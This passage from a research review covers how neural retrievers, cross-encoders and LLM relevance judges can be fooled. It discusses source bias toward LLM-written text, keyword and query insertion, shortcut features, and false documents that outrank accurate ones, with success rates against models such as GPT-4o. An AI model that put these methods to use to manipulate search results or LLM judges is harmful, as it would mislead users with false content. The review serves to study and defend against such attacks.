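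The attack also transferred better when it measured similarity with the surrogate's word vectors, at the start of the network, than with its final layer. For Qwen1.5-7B on the economics questions, recall in the top 50 fell to 30.9% with word vectors but only to 40.1% with the final layer. The differences were much smaller for the other two retrievers, and sometimes went the other way. This resembles the image experiment, in which only patterns added at the earliest layer showed any sign of transferring. Both results fit the idea that networks have more in common near the input, before each has transformed it in its own way.

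Reversing the attack to promote a document barely worked. Li, Cao and colleagues picked a random economics document and tried to make it appear for every query in the set, but its recall in the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. Hiding a document is probably easier because moving it in almost any direction away from its topic works, whereas promoting it requires moving it towards particular queries that the attacker doesn't know.

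The LLM-written text raised recall with all seven retrievers, by 2.2 to 5.2 points, which was the opposite of what the researchers had asked for. They suggest that an LLM tends to write text related to its prompt even when told not to, and here the prompt included the query. The tuned attack lacked that information, so the two columns don't show which method is better in general. But the LLM-written text wasn't tuned on any retriever, and it still moved documents up in all seven, including Qwen3-Embedding, which the tuned tokens had hardly affected.

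## Does fluency itself raise a ranker's score?

Text that an LLM writes for a query is usually both fluent and closely matched to it, so a high rank doesn't show which quality raised its score. To test fluency alone, researchers compare the ranker's scores for two texts that say the same thing but differ in fluency.

### Sentences that people corrected

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *ABNIRML* before LLM text was common. They paired sentences from English fluency tests with versions that fluent speakers had rewritten to sound natural, and used a noun phrase that appeared in both versions as the query. A pair counted as +1 if the ranker scored the rewritten sentence clearly higher, −1 if clearly lower, and 0 if the difference was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring results in a top ten.

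The average was +0.10 for a cross-encoder built on BERT and +0.12 for one built on T5, the same designs as MonoBERT and MonoT5 in the few-shot prompting study. It was +0.19 for EPIC, which encodes the query and document separately, and +0.03 for BM25. For EPIC, 3,124 of the 5,069 pairs counted as 0 because fluency made no difference that mattered. Given the average, EPIC preferred the corrected sentence in about 29% of pairs and the original in about 10%, so when fluency did make a difference, it helped about three times out of four.

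Shuffling all the words in a passage had a much larger effect (−0.38 for the BERT model and −0.72 for the T5 model). BM25 ignores word order, so its scores didn't change. But shuffling destroys meaning as well as fluency, so these figures overstate the effect of fluency. A polished style doesn't always help. In another of MacAvaney and colleagues' tests, the T5 model tended to score formal versions of online answers higher (+0.10), while the BERT model had a slight tendency to score informal ones higher (−0.05).

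### How researchers measure source bias

Researchers measure source bias, a ranker's preference for LLM-written text, by having an LLM rewrite every passage in a collection without changing its meaning. They put both versions into one collection and run the usual queries. An unbiased ranker should place each version above the other about equally often.

One common measure compares how well the ranker does at finding relevant human passages (*M*_human) and relevant LLM passages (*M*_LLM):

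$$\text{Relative }\Delta = \frac{M_{\text{human}} - M_{\text{LLM}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_{\text{human}} + M_{\text{LLM}})} \times 100\%$$

Negative values mean that the ranker favours LLM text. The simplest choice for *M* is the share of queries for which a relevant passage of that kind ranks first. If the shares are 27.7% for human text and 22.7% for LLM text, Relative Δ is about +19.9. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) omits the ½ from the printed formula, which would give 9.9 for these shares, but its tables contain 19.9. Values in the tables can therefore range from −200 to +200.

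Huang and colleagues use a different measure, ΔNDSR@5, which depends only on whether a human or an LLM wrote each of the top five results, regardless of relevance. Each position *i* has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), so first place counts most. The measure is the human passages' share of the total weight minus the LLM passages' share. If LLM passages are first, third and fifth, they have 64% of the weight and human passages have 36%, so ΔNDSR@5 is −0.28.

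### The case for perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *PERPLEXITY-TRAP*, argue that low perplexity causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at six sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often an LLM picks a less probable word, so a low temperature produces more predictable text. For each temperature, they calculated the relevant passages' average perplexity and their average score from ANCE, an embedding retriever. Lower perplexity went with higher scores, with a correlation below −0.8 on all three datasets.

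These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from six averages. Averaging removes the differences between individual passages, so the correlation could be close to −1 even if perplexity had almost no influence on which of two passages ranks higher. The experiment shows the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size.

Rewriting might also have changed what the passages said. Human annotators compared 360 rewrites with their originals and found 356 equally relevant to the query, preferring the LLM version in the other four. This rules out large changes in relevance, but differences too small for an annotator to notice can still change a retriever's score.

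A passage's meaning can affect both its perplexity and its score, so a correlation between the two may not be causal. To account for small changes in meaning, Wang and colleagues used two-stage regression, a method from economics. It needs an instrument, something that changes perplexity but has no other connection to the score. They used the passage's source, *S*, which is 1 for an LLM and 0 for a human.

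The first stage estimates how much the source changes perplexity, *P*, and the second relates the ranker's score, *R*, to the perplexity that the first stage predicts:

$$P = \beta_1 S + \text{rest}, \qquad R = \beta_2\,(\beta_1 S) + \text{rest}$$

Since *S* has only two values, this amounts to dividing one average difference by another:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\bar R_{\text{LLM}} - \bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{LLM}} - \bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

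In one run on general web questions, β₁ and ANCE's β₂ were both −0.44, so the LLM versions scored about 0.19 higher on ANCE's scale (−0.44 × −0.44).

The table gives the main estimates of β₂, with *p*-values in brackets. A negative coefficient means lower perplexity goes with a higher score. The retrievers use different scales, so the sizes of the coefficients are comparable only within a row.

| Retriever | Web questions (DL19) | COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | Scientific papers (SCIDOCS) |
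|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32 (0.0001) | −1.69 (0.02) | −2.44 (0.06) |
| RoBERTa | −28.15 (<0.0001) | +2.42 (0.08) | −6.42 (0.002) |
| ANCE | −0.52 (0.009) | +0.09 (0.21) | −0.23 (0.15) |
| TAS-B | −0.96 (0.01) | −0.48 (0.006) | −0.39 (0.10) |
| Contriever | −0.02 (0.33) | −0.05 (<0.0001) | −0.02 (0.24) |
| coCondenser | −0.69 (0.03) | −0.32 (0.008) | −0.26 (0.41) |

Sixteen of the 18 coefficients are negative, but only ten are significant at the 5% level, and only one of those is on SCIDOCS.

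The bigger problem is that the method uses LLM rewriting as its instrument, which works only if rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but it is probably false. In the benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, Llama 2's versions of the COVID-19 passages are about 16% shorter than the originals, and its versions generally use slightly rarer words. If a retriever favours short passages, the estimated effect of perplexity includes that preference. The coefficients are reasonable evidence that these retrievers favour LLM text, but they can't show that perplexity is the reason.

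### The argument from gradients

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect the effect. Most retrievers start from a model such as BERT, which learned language by predicting hidden words. Further training then teaches the model to score documents. The researchers compare the gradients of the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{retrieval}}}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{language}}}{\partial d}$$

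Here *d* holds the document's token vectors, and *K* contains only positive numbers, which multiply the language gradient entry by entry. The retrieval loss falls as the score rises, so if the equation holds, a small change to any number in *d* that makes the document more predictable also raises its score.

The proof requires three conditions. The averaged vectors of the query and the relevant document must point in the same direction. The rows of the weight matrix that turns vectors back into words must be perpendicular and have length 1. And the encoder and this word-predicting layer must be exact inverses after retrieval training, which is hard to accept because that training changes the encoder. The proof also replaces a standard nonlinear step with a linear one, and it covers only embedding retrievers that average their token vectors, so it doesn't apply to cross-encoders.

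If a retriever inherits its preference from language-model training, the preference should already be present before training on relevance labels, which is easy to test.

### Retrievers before and after relevance training

Xion and Nejdl tested this with four retrievers trained without human relevance labels, on raw text or automatically generated queries. They then tested versions of the same retrievers trained on MS MARCO, on human passages from the test collection, and on Llama 2's versions of those passages. SciFact contains scientific claims, and NQ320K is a version of the Natural Questions search dataset. The figures are Relative Δ for first place, and negative values favour LLM text.

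| Retriever and dataset | No relevance labels | MS MARCO | Same collection, human text | Same collection, LLM text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
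| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Without training on relevance labels, four of the eight results favour LLM text and four favour human text. This is strong evidence that retrievers do not all inherit a preference for LLM text from their language models. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight favour LLM text.

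Contriever shows the change most clearly. Before MS MARCO training, on SciFact's 300 test queries, the human version of a relevant passage came first for 83 queries and the LLM version for 68. After training, the counts were 72 and 93. Either result could be chance on its own, but the same reversal appears on NQ320K, which has 7,830 queries.

In three of the eight cases, the preference for LLM text weakened or disappeared after MS MARCO training, so Xion and Nejdl slightly overstate the result when they say that this training consistently shifts rankings toward LLM text. The large negative values for the two AugTriever models on SciFact are also fragile, because each rests on fewer than 30 queries. Training cut the share of queries for which these models ranked a relevant passage first from about 47% to under 10%.

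The last two columns suggest that a retriever also learns to favour the kind of text it trained on. All four retrievers favoured human text on NQ320K after training on its human passages, but only one did after training on LLM versions of them.

Xion and Nejdl then tested the perplexity explanation directly. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to the retriever itself. For each pair, they checked whether the more predictable version also had the higher score. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Contriever's agreement on SciFact was 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after.

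This is a real problem for the perplexity explanation, but the test has a weakness. BERT's word-predicting layer was built for BERT's own vectors, so it may estimate perplexity poorly once training has changed the encoder. Wang and colleagues used a similar combination and found that Contriever didn't fit the pattern of the other retrievers. Perplexity from a separate language model might agree better with the scores. Near-chance agreement on individual pairs is also compatible with a strong correlation between averages, because a tendency too slight to notice in single pairs can become clear when thousands are averaged.

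### Relevance labels as a cause

Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 13 embedding retrievers on 14 datasets. The counts below, from their results, show how often each group favoured LLM text.

| Group | Retrievers | Results that favoured LLM text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly on relevance labels | 5 | 70 of 70 |
| General-purpose embedding models | 5 | 29 of 70 |
| Trained without relevance labels | 3 | 16 of 42 |
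| The same three after MS MARCO training | 3 | 38 of 42 |

The last two rows are the best evidence, because they compare the same models before and after training. The general-purpose models are harder to interpret. Some also learned from relevance labels, along with much other data that may have diluted the effect. They also differ a lot from one another, with GTE favouring LLM text on 13 of the 14 datasets and BCE on only two.

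The proposed cause is that the passages marked relevant in training resemble LLM text. In MS MARCO, their perplexity averages 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of other passages. The perplexity of Llama 2's versions is 0.27 standard deviations lower than that of the human originals. The relevant passages and Llama 2's versions also use slightly rarer words, by 0.05 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively, which Huang and colleagues treat as a sign of more specific vocabulary. These differences are small. If perplexity were normally distributed, a random relevant passage would have lower perplexity than a random other passage about 56% of the time.

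Even a small difference can affect training. With the usual loss, and a network flexible enough to learn any function, the best possible score is

$$s^*(q,d) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(d \mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(d \mid q)} + C(q)$$

where *p*_pos is the probability of seeing the passage as a relevant example, *p*_neg is the probability of seeing it as a negative example, and *C*(*q*) is the same for every passage. Suppose that, among passages with equally suitable content, 60% of the relevant examples are fluent but only 50% of the negative ones are. These are invented figures. A fluent passage then gains ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and a clumsy one loses ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. The difference of about 0.4 has nothing to do with the query. The retriever has learned correctly from its training data that fluent passages are more often labelled relevant.

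Huang and colleagues looked for this signal in the retrievers' vectors. They calculated the average shift from a human passage to its LLM version, and the average shift from a negative training passage to a relevant one. On most datasets, the two shifts pointed in more similar directions than random vectors would. The similarity was also far greater than when they randomly reversed the human-to-LLM shifts. Removing the LLM direction from the passage vectors cut the preference roughly in half on five datasets. But individual passages vary a lot, and in one example the rewrite moved the vector the opposite way.

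In the most convincing experiment, the researchers trained several BERT retrievers on MS MARCO, varying only the negative examples, and averaged ΔNDSR@5 over the 14 datasets.

| Source of the negative examples | Average ΔNDSR@5 |
|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other queries in the batch | −0.023 |
| Relevant passages for other queries, chosen by BM25 | −0.023 |
| Passages in the batch plus hard negatives from the collection | −0.097 |
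| Hard negatives from the collection only | −0.109 |

Hard negatives are passages that look relevant but have no relevant label. In the first two rows, the positive and negative examples both come from passages labeled relevant, so fluency can't separate them, and the preference nearly disappears. The BM25 row shows that hard negatives are not themselves the problem. But the experiment doesn't isolate fluency, since relevant passages may differ from the rest of the collection in many other ways. Huang and colleagues describe relevance supervision as a plausible contributor, not the only cause.

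The choice of negatives may also explain why two studies of retrievers trained on Natural Questions data got opposite results. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favoured human text after training on NQ320K, but DPR, which Huang and colleagues tested, favoured LLM text on all 14 datasets. DPR's training included hard negatives from BM25, while Xion and Nejdl don't mention any. Another possible explanation is that Xion and Nejdl tested their retrievers on the collection they had trained them on, which could have made the human wording familiar.

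Passage length explains part of the preference. Huang and colleagues had a Qwen model write new versions that averaged 3% to 45% longer than the originals, depending on the dataset. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured LLM text in 64 of 70 results, but their average ΔNDSR@5 shrank from about −0.105 to −0.047. Length may therefore account for more than half of the original preference, although the change of writing model could also have contributed to the drop.

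### What a weak preference can decide

Huang and colleagues also correlated perplexity with retrieval scores across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. For the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, the correlations were between −0.021 and −0.033. Perplexity therefore accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in these retrievers' scores (0.033 squared).

A weak effect can still decide a close contest. Suppose a fluent page gains *b* from its fluency, and its match to the query differs from a rival's by a random amount with a standard deviation of τ. If that amount is normally distributed around zero, the fluent page wins with probability

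$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\tau}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Taking the correlation at face value, a page whose perplexity is one standard deviation lower gains about 0.03 standard deviations in score. If rivals typically differ by a full standard deviation, the fluent page wins 51% of the time. If they typically differ by only 0.05, it wins 73% of the time.

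Tests of source bias compare two versions of a passage that say the same thing, so even a weak preference can decide which one ranks higher. In a real search, competing pages contain different information and vary more in how well they match the query, so fluency should matter less.

The perplexity effect may be too small to explain even the results with paired versions. Llama 2's versions have perplexity only 0.27 standard deviations lower than the originals, which corresponds to a gain of less than 0.01 standard deviations in score. This estimate is rough because the correlation doesn't cleanly measure cause and effect, but it suggests that length, vocabulary and other features of LLM text explain much of the results.

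### Newer writing models

Most of these experiments used text from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Limited evidence suggests that newer LLMs benefit less from source bias, even though they write better. Wang and colleagues also tested rewrites of SciFact by three other LLMs. Averaged over their six retrievers, Relative Δ for the top three results was −13.6 with Llama 2, −11.3 with GPT-3.5, −7.4 with Mistral and −4.4 with GPT-4. One retriever favoured the human passages over GPT-4's versions.

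Huang and colleagues tested text written by a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, on five datasets. All five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured its text on every dataset. The preference therefore isn't limited to Llama 2's text, but it was about a quarter weaker for Qwen3-32B's, averaging 0.091 compared with 0.123 on the same datasets. None of these studies used a writing model from 2026.

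### Which rankers the premise fits

The premise that rankers reward fluency best fits embedding retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels, especially those trained with hard negatives. Even these retrievers give LLM passages only a modest advantage. At their average ΔNDSR@5 of about −0.10, LLM passages hold roughly 55% of the weight in the top five and human passages 45%.

For general-purpose embedding models, the direction of the preference depends on the model and the data. The two OpenAI models in the few-shot prompting study probably belong to this group, but OpenAI has not published their training data, and none of these studies tested them for source bias. The fact that they are neural networks is not enough to conclude that they reward fluency.

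The evidence on cross-encoders is mixed. MacAvaney and colleagues found a small preference for corrected sentences, but *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found almost none for LLM rewrites. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and RankT5, a reranker built on a large T5 model, scored both versions. Most scores barely changed, and increases were about as common as decreases. The results may differ because correcting clumsy English changes a text more than rewording a web passage that already reads well.

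Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a relevance judge, didn't favour the rewrites either. It graded the same passages and gave the rewritten ones slightly more low grades than the originals. When the researchers took rankings ordered by human relevance grades and replaced the passages with their rewrites, the judge's overall score went from 0.883 to 0.868 on one set of queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on another. Neither change was statistically significant. A four-grade scale could hide a very small preference, but RankT5's continuous scores showed no consistent preference either. These results cover one writing model and one judge, both from the Gemini family.

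The judge did have a different bias, which may matter more for adversarial text. On one set of queries, the ideal ordering scored 0.892 under human grades, and a ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. Under the Gemini judge's grades, the ideal ordering scored 0.864 and the ranker scored 0.947. The judge seems to share the LLM ranker's errors about relevance. If so, a document that fools an LLM ranker may also get a high grade from an LLM judge. None of the studies ran the paired test on an LLM reranker that reorders a whole list.

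BM25 doesn't measure fluency, so rewriting a text can change its score only by changing the words or the length. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching rankers sometimes favour LLM text and sometimes human text.

This source bias is far too small to explain help-defeat rates above 90%, such as those in the few-shot prompting study. Fluency may have decided the order there when scores were close, but a close match with the query probably mattered much more.

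## Does matching the query count for more than answering it?

Bigdeli and colleagues say neural rankers are vulnerable because they are sensitive to fluency and semantic match. Fluency has a small effect that varies between rankers. Semantic match has a much larger effect, but it can mean that a page repeats the query's words, covers the same subject, answers the query, or answers it correctly. Keyword stuffing only repeats the words. The false documents in the few-shot prompting study mostly did everything except answer correctly, so only a ranker that responds to correctness could be expected to place them lower.

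### A score with three weights

Imagine a ranker that adds up three qualities of a page, each measured from 0 to 1:

$$s = w_M M + w_F F + w_C C$$

*M* is the match with the query, *F* is fluency, and *C* is 1 if the page's answer is true and 0 if it is false. A false page with match *M′* and fluency *F′* beats an accurate one if

$$w_M(M'-M) + w_F(F'-F) > w_C$$

Suppose the weights are 0.85 for match, 0.10 for fluency and 0.05 for correctness. An accurate page with a match of 0.70 and a fluency of 0.80 scores 0.725, while a false page with a match of 0.80 and a fluency of 0.90 scores 0.770 and ranks higher. If the two pages were equally fluent, the false one would need a match score only about 0.06 higher. If they matched the query equally well, it would need a fluency score 0.50 higher, which is hard to achieve against a page that already reads well. With weights of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30,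 the accurate page scores 0.80 and the false page 0.57, and an equally fluent false page would need a match score more than 0.50 higher to outrank the accurate one.

These numbers are invented, and real rankers don't calculate the three qualities separately, but the model suggests a way to measure the weight on correctness. If two pages have the same match and fluency and only one is true, the difference in their scores is *w*_C. The fact-inversion method in the few-shot study is fairly close to this test, and its results suggest a weight near zero for those four rankers.

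*VerTox* gives scores for two examples. In one, an accurate description of the "Fair Tax" scored 0.801 and an entirely false one scored 0.915. In the other, the accurate page scored 0.571 and the false page 0.695, while two older attacks that produce garbled text scored only 0.351 and 0.474. The garbling may have lowered the scores by making the text less fluent or by damaging its match with the query. Two examples are also too few to show how often false pages outscore accurate ones.

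### Word matching

BM25 gives no weight at all to fluency or correctness. A common version of its formula is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* in the query. *N* is the number of documents in the collection, *n*ₜ is the number that contain *t*, and *f*ₜ is how often *t* occurs in document *d*. |*d*| is the document's length, and *L* is the average document length. The operator chooses *k*₁ and *b*, often about 1.2 and 0.75.

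If the query is "ice burn" and, in a collection of a million pages, 10,000 contain "ice" and 5,000 contain "burn", the logarithms are 4.61 and 5.30. A page of average length that uses "ice" three times and "burn" twice then scores 4.61 × 1.57 + 5.30 × 1.38, or about 14.5.

Everything in the formula is a count, so shuffling the page's words leaves the score exactly the same, although nobody could read the result.

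So a ranker can be fooled even if it is insensitive to fluency. Bigdeli and colleagues limited their claim to neural rankers, so BM25 doesn't contradict it, but BM25 does show that only one of their two properties is necessary.

BM25 still gives an attacker little reason to write unreadable text. On a page of average length, one mention of a word multiplies its weight by 1, three mentions by 1.57 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. An ordinary page that uses each query word three times therefore gets 71% of the maximum score.

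### Shortcuts in embedding retrievers

An embedding retriever can match synonyms, so it should depend less on exact wording. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested what raises a document's score in these models by comparing pairs of documents that differ in one respect. The researchers took facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles and turned them into questions, such as where a certain congressman was born. They knew which sentence answered each question, so they could move that sentence or change the text around it. Each test used 250 questions.

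In the following tests, both documents contained the answer, so a retriever that cared only about the answer would have scored them about equally.

| Property | Document that scored higher | Document that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Answer in the first sentence | Same sentences, with the answer further down |
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence followed by the rest of the article |
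| Repetition | Answer plus two sentences that name the subject | Answer plus two sentences that don't |
| Literal wording | Subject's name in the same form as in the question | Another form of the same name |

The researchers report each preference as a paired *t*-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

With 250 pairs, *t* values beyond ±1.97 are statistically significant, and dividing *t* by √250 gives the average difference in standard deviations. When a question used the short form of a name, the preference for documents with the same short form had a *t* of 14.37 for the MS MARCO version of Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+, or about 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the document with the literal match scored higher in about 82% of pairs for Contriever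 and 85% for Dragon+.

Whether a document contained the answer also mattered, but often less than these shortcuts. When one document contained the answer and the other had a different sentence about the same subject, the two Dragon models favoured the document with the answer most clearly. The original Contriever, which was not trained on relevance labels, favoured the one without it. Training on relevance labels therefore seems to teach a retriever something about what an answer looks like.

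Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the shortcuts in one document, which named the subject twice and included a sentence about the subject that did not answer the question. The competing document contained the answer, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. Contriever ranked the document with the answer higher for only one of the 250 questions (0.4%), and Dragon+ for three (1.2%). The highest rates were 7.6% for ColBERTv2, which compares the query and document token by token, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever than the others.

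This test is much harder than ordinary search. All the shortcuts favour the document without the answer, and eight of the other document's nine sentences come from an unrelated article. The six smaller retrievers found 41–75% of the relevant passages in their top ten on Natural Questions, from a collection of 2.7 million, so they don't fail this often in normal use. Still, the test shows that the shortcuts together can outweigh the presence of an answer.

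In a further version, Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the document with the shortcuts, and the retrievers ranked this document above the accurate one 100% of the time. The false sentence named the subject once more and had the form of an answer, so a document with a true answer in the same place might have ranked just as high. Any penalty for falsehood was too small to change the order of a single pair.

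A page that an LLM writes for a query probably has most of these features even if the LLM isn't told to exploit a ranker. This may have helped the few-shot documents outrank accurate web pages. However, Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test the two OpenAI embedding models from the few-shot study, and those models may not favor the same features.

### Query words in unrelated text

Tamber and Lin ran the same two kinds of attack on five embedding retrievers, four cross-encoders and two LLM relevance judges. In the first, they inserted the query into an unrelated passage or an equally long string of random words. In the second, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a passage that answered the query. Most of the queries and passages came from MS MARCO.

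An attack fully succeeded if the altered passage ranked first or, for a judge, received the top grade of 3. The embedding retrievers ranked it against 8.8 million passages and the cross-encoders against the top 100 from BM25, so success rates are easier to compare within a model type than between types. The table shows the percentage of attacks that fully succeeded against seven of the models when the text was inserted at the start of the passage.

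| Ranker | Query three times in an unrelated passage | Query three times in random words | Unrelated sentence in a relevant web passage | Unrelated sentence in a 200-word LLM passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (embedding) | 17.5 | 43.5 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| BGE-large (embedding) | 12.0 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 34.8 |
| MonoT5-base (cross-encoder) | 29.3 | 32.8 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| MonoT5-large (cross-encoder) | 27.2 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
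| RankT5-base (cross-encoder) | 15.7 | 23.3 | 7.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 100.0 |

Query words in unrelated text often fooled the embedding retrievers and cross-encoders. A single copy of the query was much less effective. It never moved an unrelated passage to first place with BGE-large, and did so in 7.6% of trials with MonoT5-base. Inserting only the main words of the query also worked, but less well than inserting the whole query. GPT-4o almost never gave such passages a high grade, regardless of how many copies they contained or where the copies were placed.

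Inserting the query into random words usually worked better than inserting it into a real passage, which is further evidence that fluency doesn't strongly affect these rankers. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query words have more influence when the text around them is incoherent. In an embedding retriever, for example, a coherent passage about gardening may shift the text's vector towards gardening, while random words don't shift it consistently in any direction.

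The query's position mattered for cross-encoders as well as embedding retrievers. When an unrelated passage contained one copy of the query, MonoT5-base ranked the passage first in 7.6% of trials if the query came at the start and in none if it came at the end. RankT5-base was an exception, with rates of 1.9% for the start and 2.5% for the end.

Results on MS MARCO may make cross-encoders look safer than they are on other subjects. On Climate-FEVER, where the queries are claims about climate change, adding one copy of the query to an unrelated passage made MonoT5-large rank it first in 98.9% of trials, compared with 4.5% on MS MARCO. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the rate was 85.2%. Tamber and Lin think this may be because a passage that repeats a claim seems to support it, whereas repeating a question doesn't answer it. But the rate was also 74.6% on a set of finance questions,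 so the form of the query can't be the whole explanation. MonoT5 was trained on MS MARCO and may be better at recognising irrelevant text there.

### Unrelated text in a relevant passage

The results for inserted sentences are harder to interpret because the altered passage still answers the query. When Tamber and Lin altered a ranker's top passage, the original presumably stayed in the collection, so the altered version had to outrank it to come first. With MonoT5-base, only 0.4% of altered passages came first, but 57.3% reached the top five, which is about where a slightly worse copy of the best passage belongs. The 200-word passages came from GPT-4o and had no clean copy to compete with, which alone could explain much of the increase in the last column. They also had more relevant text to offset the inserted sentence.

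GPT-4o's grades have a similar problem. The scale allows a 2 for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information", which arguably describes a good answer with one stray sentence. If so, GPT-4o's grades were one grade too high for 53.2% of the web passages and for every 200-word LLM passage. That error is much smaller than giving full marks to nonsense.

Some of GPT-4o's grading is still odd. Adding a second unrelated sentence slightly increased its share of perfect grades, from 53.2% to 55.7%. It gave perfect grades more often when an unrelated sentence came at the start of the passage (53.2%) than at the end (30.6%), while most of the retrievers and cross-encoders showed the opposite pattern. In a comparison matched for sentence length, GPT-4o's share of perfect grades fell from 63.1% with random sentences to 41.4% with potentially hateful ones. The embedding retrievers did not penalise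 the hateful versions in this way, and several ranked them slightly higher.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. BGE-large was less vulnerable than BGE-base to unrelated passages containing the query, but more vulnerable to inserted sentences. MonoT5-large and MonoT5-base each did better on some attacks. GPT-4o gave perfect grades to passages with an inserted sentence more than twice as often as the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's lower rate may partly reflect stricter or less consistent grading, since it gave perfect grades to only 0.4% of the altered 100-word LLM passages, compared with 98.6% for GPT-4o.

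Some altered passages fooled both rankers, BGE-large and MonoT5-large, as well as GPT-4o, while others fooled only one or two of the three models. Many of the successful passages that contained the query fooled both rankers. The passages that fooled GPT-4o as well as the rankers were mostly those with an inserted sentence.

None of these passages was a false answer to the query. The most relevant result for few-shot adversarial prompting is that GPT-4o ignored query words in text about something else. An attacker therefore can't rely on keyword stuffing to fool it, but wouldn't need to with a false document that addresses the query throughout.

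### Why two studies of LLM judges disagree

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Tamber and Lin. They tested nine LLMs from four companies with three prompts and concluded that query words strongly influence LLM judges. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of random-word texts as perfectly relevant just because they contained the query.

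The choice of LLM explains a large part of the disagreement. The 26% is for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, while Tamber and Lin tested the newer GPT-4o. Alaofi and colleagues also tested an earlier version of GPT-4o and found it highly resistant, especially when the rest of the text was random words. The prompt can't explain the disagreement, because Tamber and Lin used the same simple prompt.

The two studies also used different passages. Alaofi and colleagues used random words, as well as passages that search systems had returned for the query but that both a human assessor and the LLM had graded 0. These passages were often on a related subject, and adding the query to them raised the grades given by all nine LLMs more than adding it to random words did. Tamber and Lin drew their unrelated passages at random from all of MS MARCO, so most had nothing to do with the query.

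The two studies also count errors differently. Alaofi and colleagues measured the average error, so a rise in grade from 0 to 1 counted. Most of GPT-4's errors on the retrieved passages were of this size. Tamber and Lin counted only grades of 2 and 3, so they would have recorded the same rise as a failed attack.

Another of Tamber and Lin's experiments supports this explanation. They took passages that GPT-4o had graded 2 and put the query at the start. The grade rose to 3 in 46.0% of cases and fell below 2 in about 6%. The same insertion never gave an unrelated passage a grade of 2 or 3. GPT-4o therefore responds to query words, but mainly when the passage is already related to the query. With BGE-large and MonoT5-large, inserting the query moved passages from fifth place to first in 54.6% and 71.1% of cases, respectively.

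Alaofi and colleagues' ordinary grading data show a similar pattern. Passages that GPT-4o wrongly called relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. Measured against human grades, the larger LLMs were right 82–98% of the time when they graded a passage "not relevant" but only 39–69% of the time when they graded it "relevant". If an operator used one of these LLMs as a filter, a "relevant" grade would therefore be much weaker evidence than a "not relevant" grade.

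### Small judges and inflated grades

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, looked for the same weakness in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a four-grade scale, the models graded 45–67% of passages higher than human assessors had, and 5–12% lower. Most of the inflation was modest, such as calling an irrelevant passage somewhat relevant. The models' confidence did not help identify the errors. Qwen-3-8B, for example, assigned its grade an average probability of about 0.98 whether it was right or wrong to call a passage relevant.

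Their most useful experiment tested matching the query separately from answering it. They added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. One version answered the query without using any of its main words. For the query "do goldfish grow", it called goldfish "orange cyprinids". Another version used the main words but didn't answer the query, and a third was the query itself.

Most of the models gave passages with a real answer a grade of 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. Gemma-3-4B gave similar grades to passages that had only the query's words and a perfect 3 to most passages with the full query, so for this model, repeating the question counted for more than answering it. Qwen-3-8B mostly gave a 0 to passages that had the query's words but no answer. Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B were both fairly resistant to the full query.

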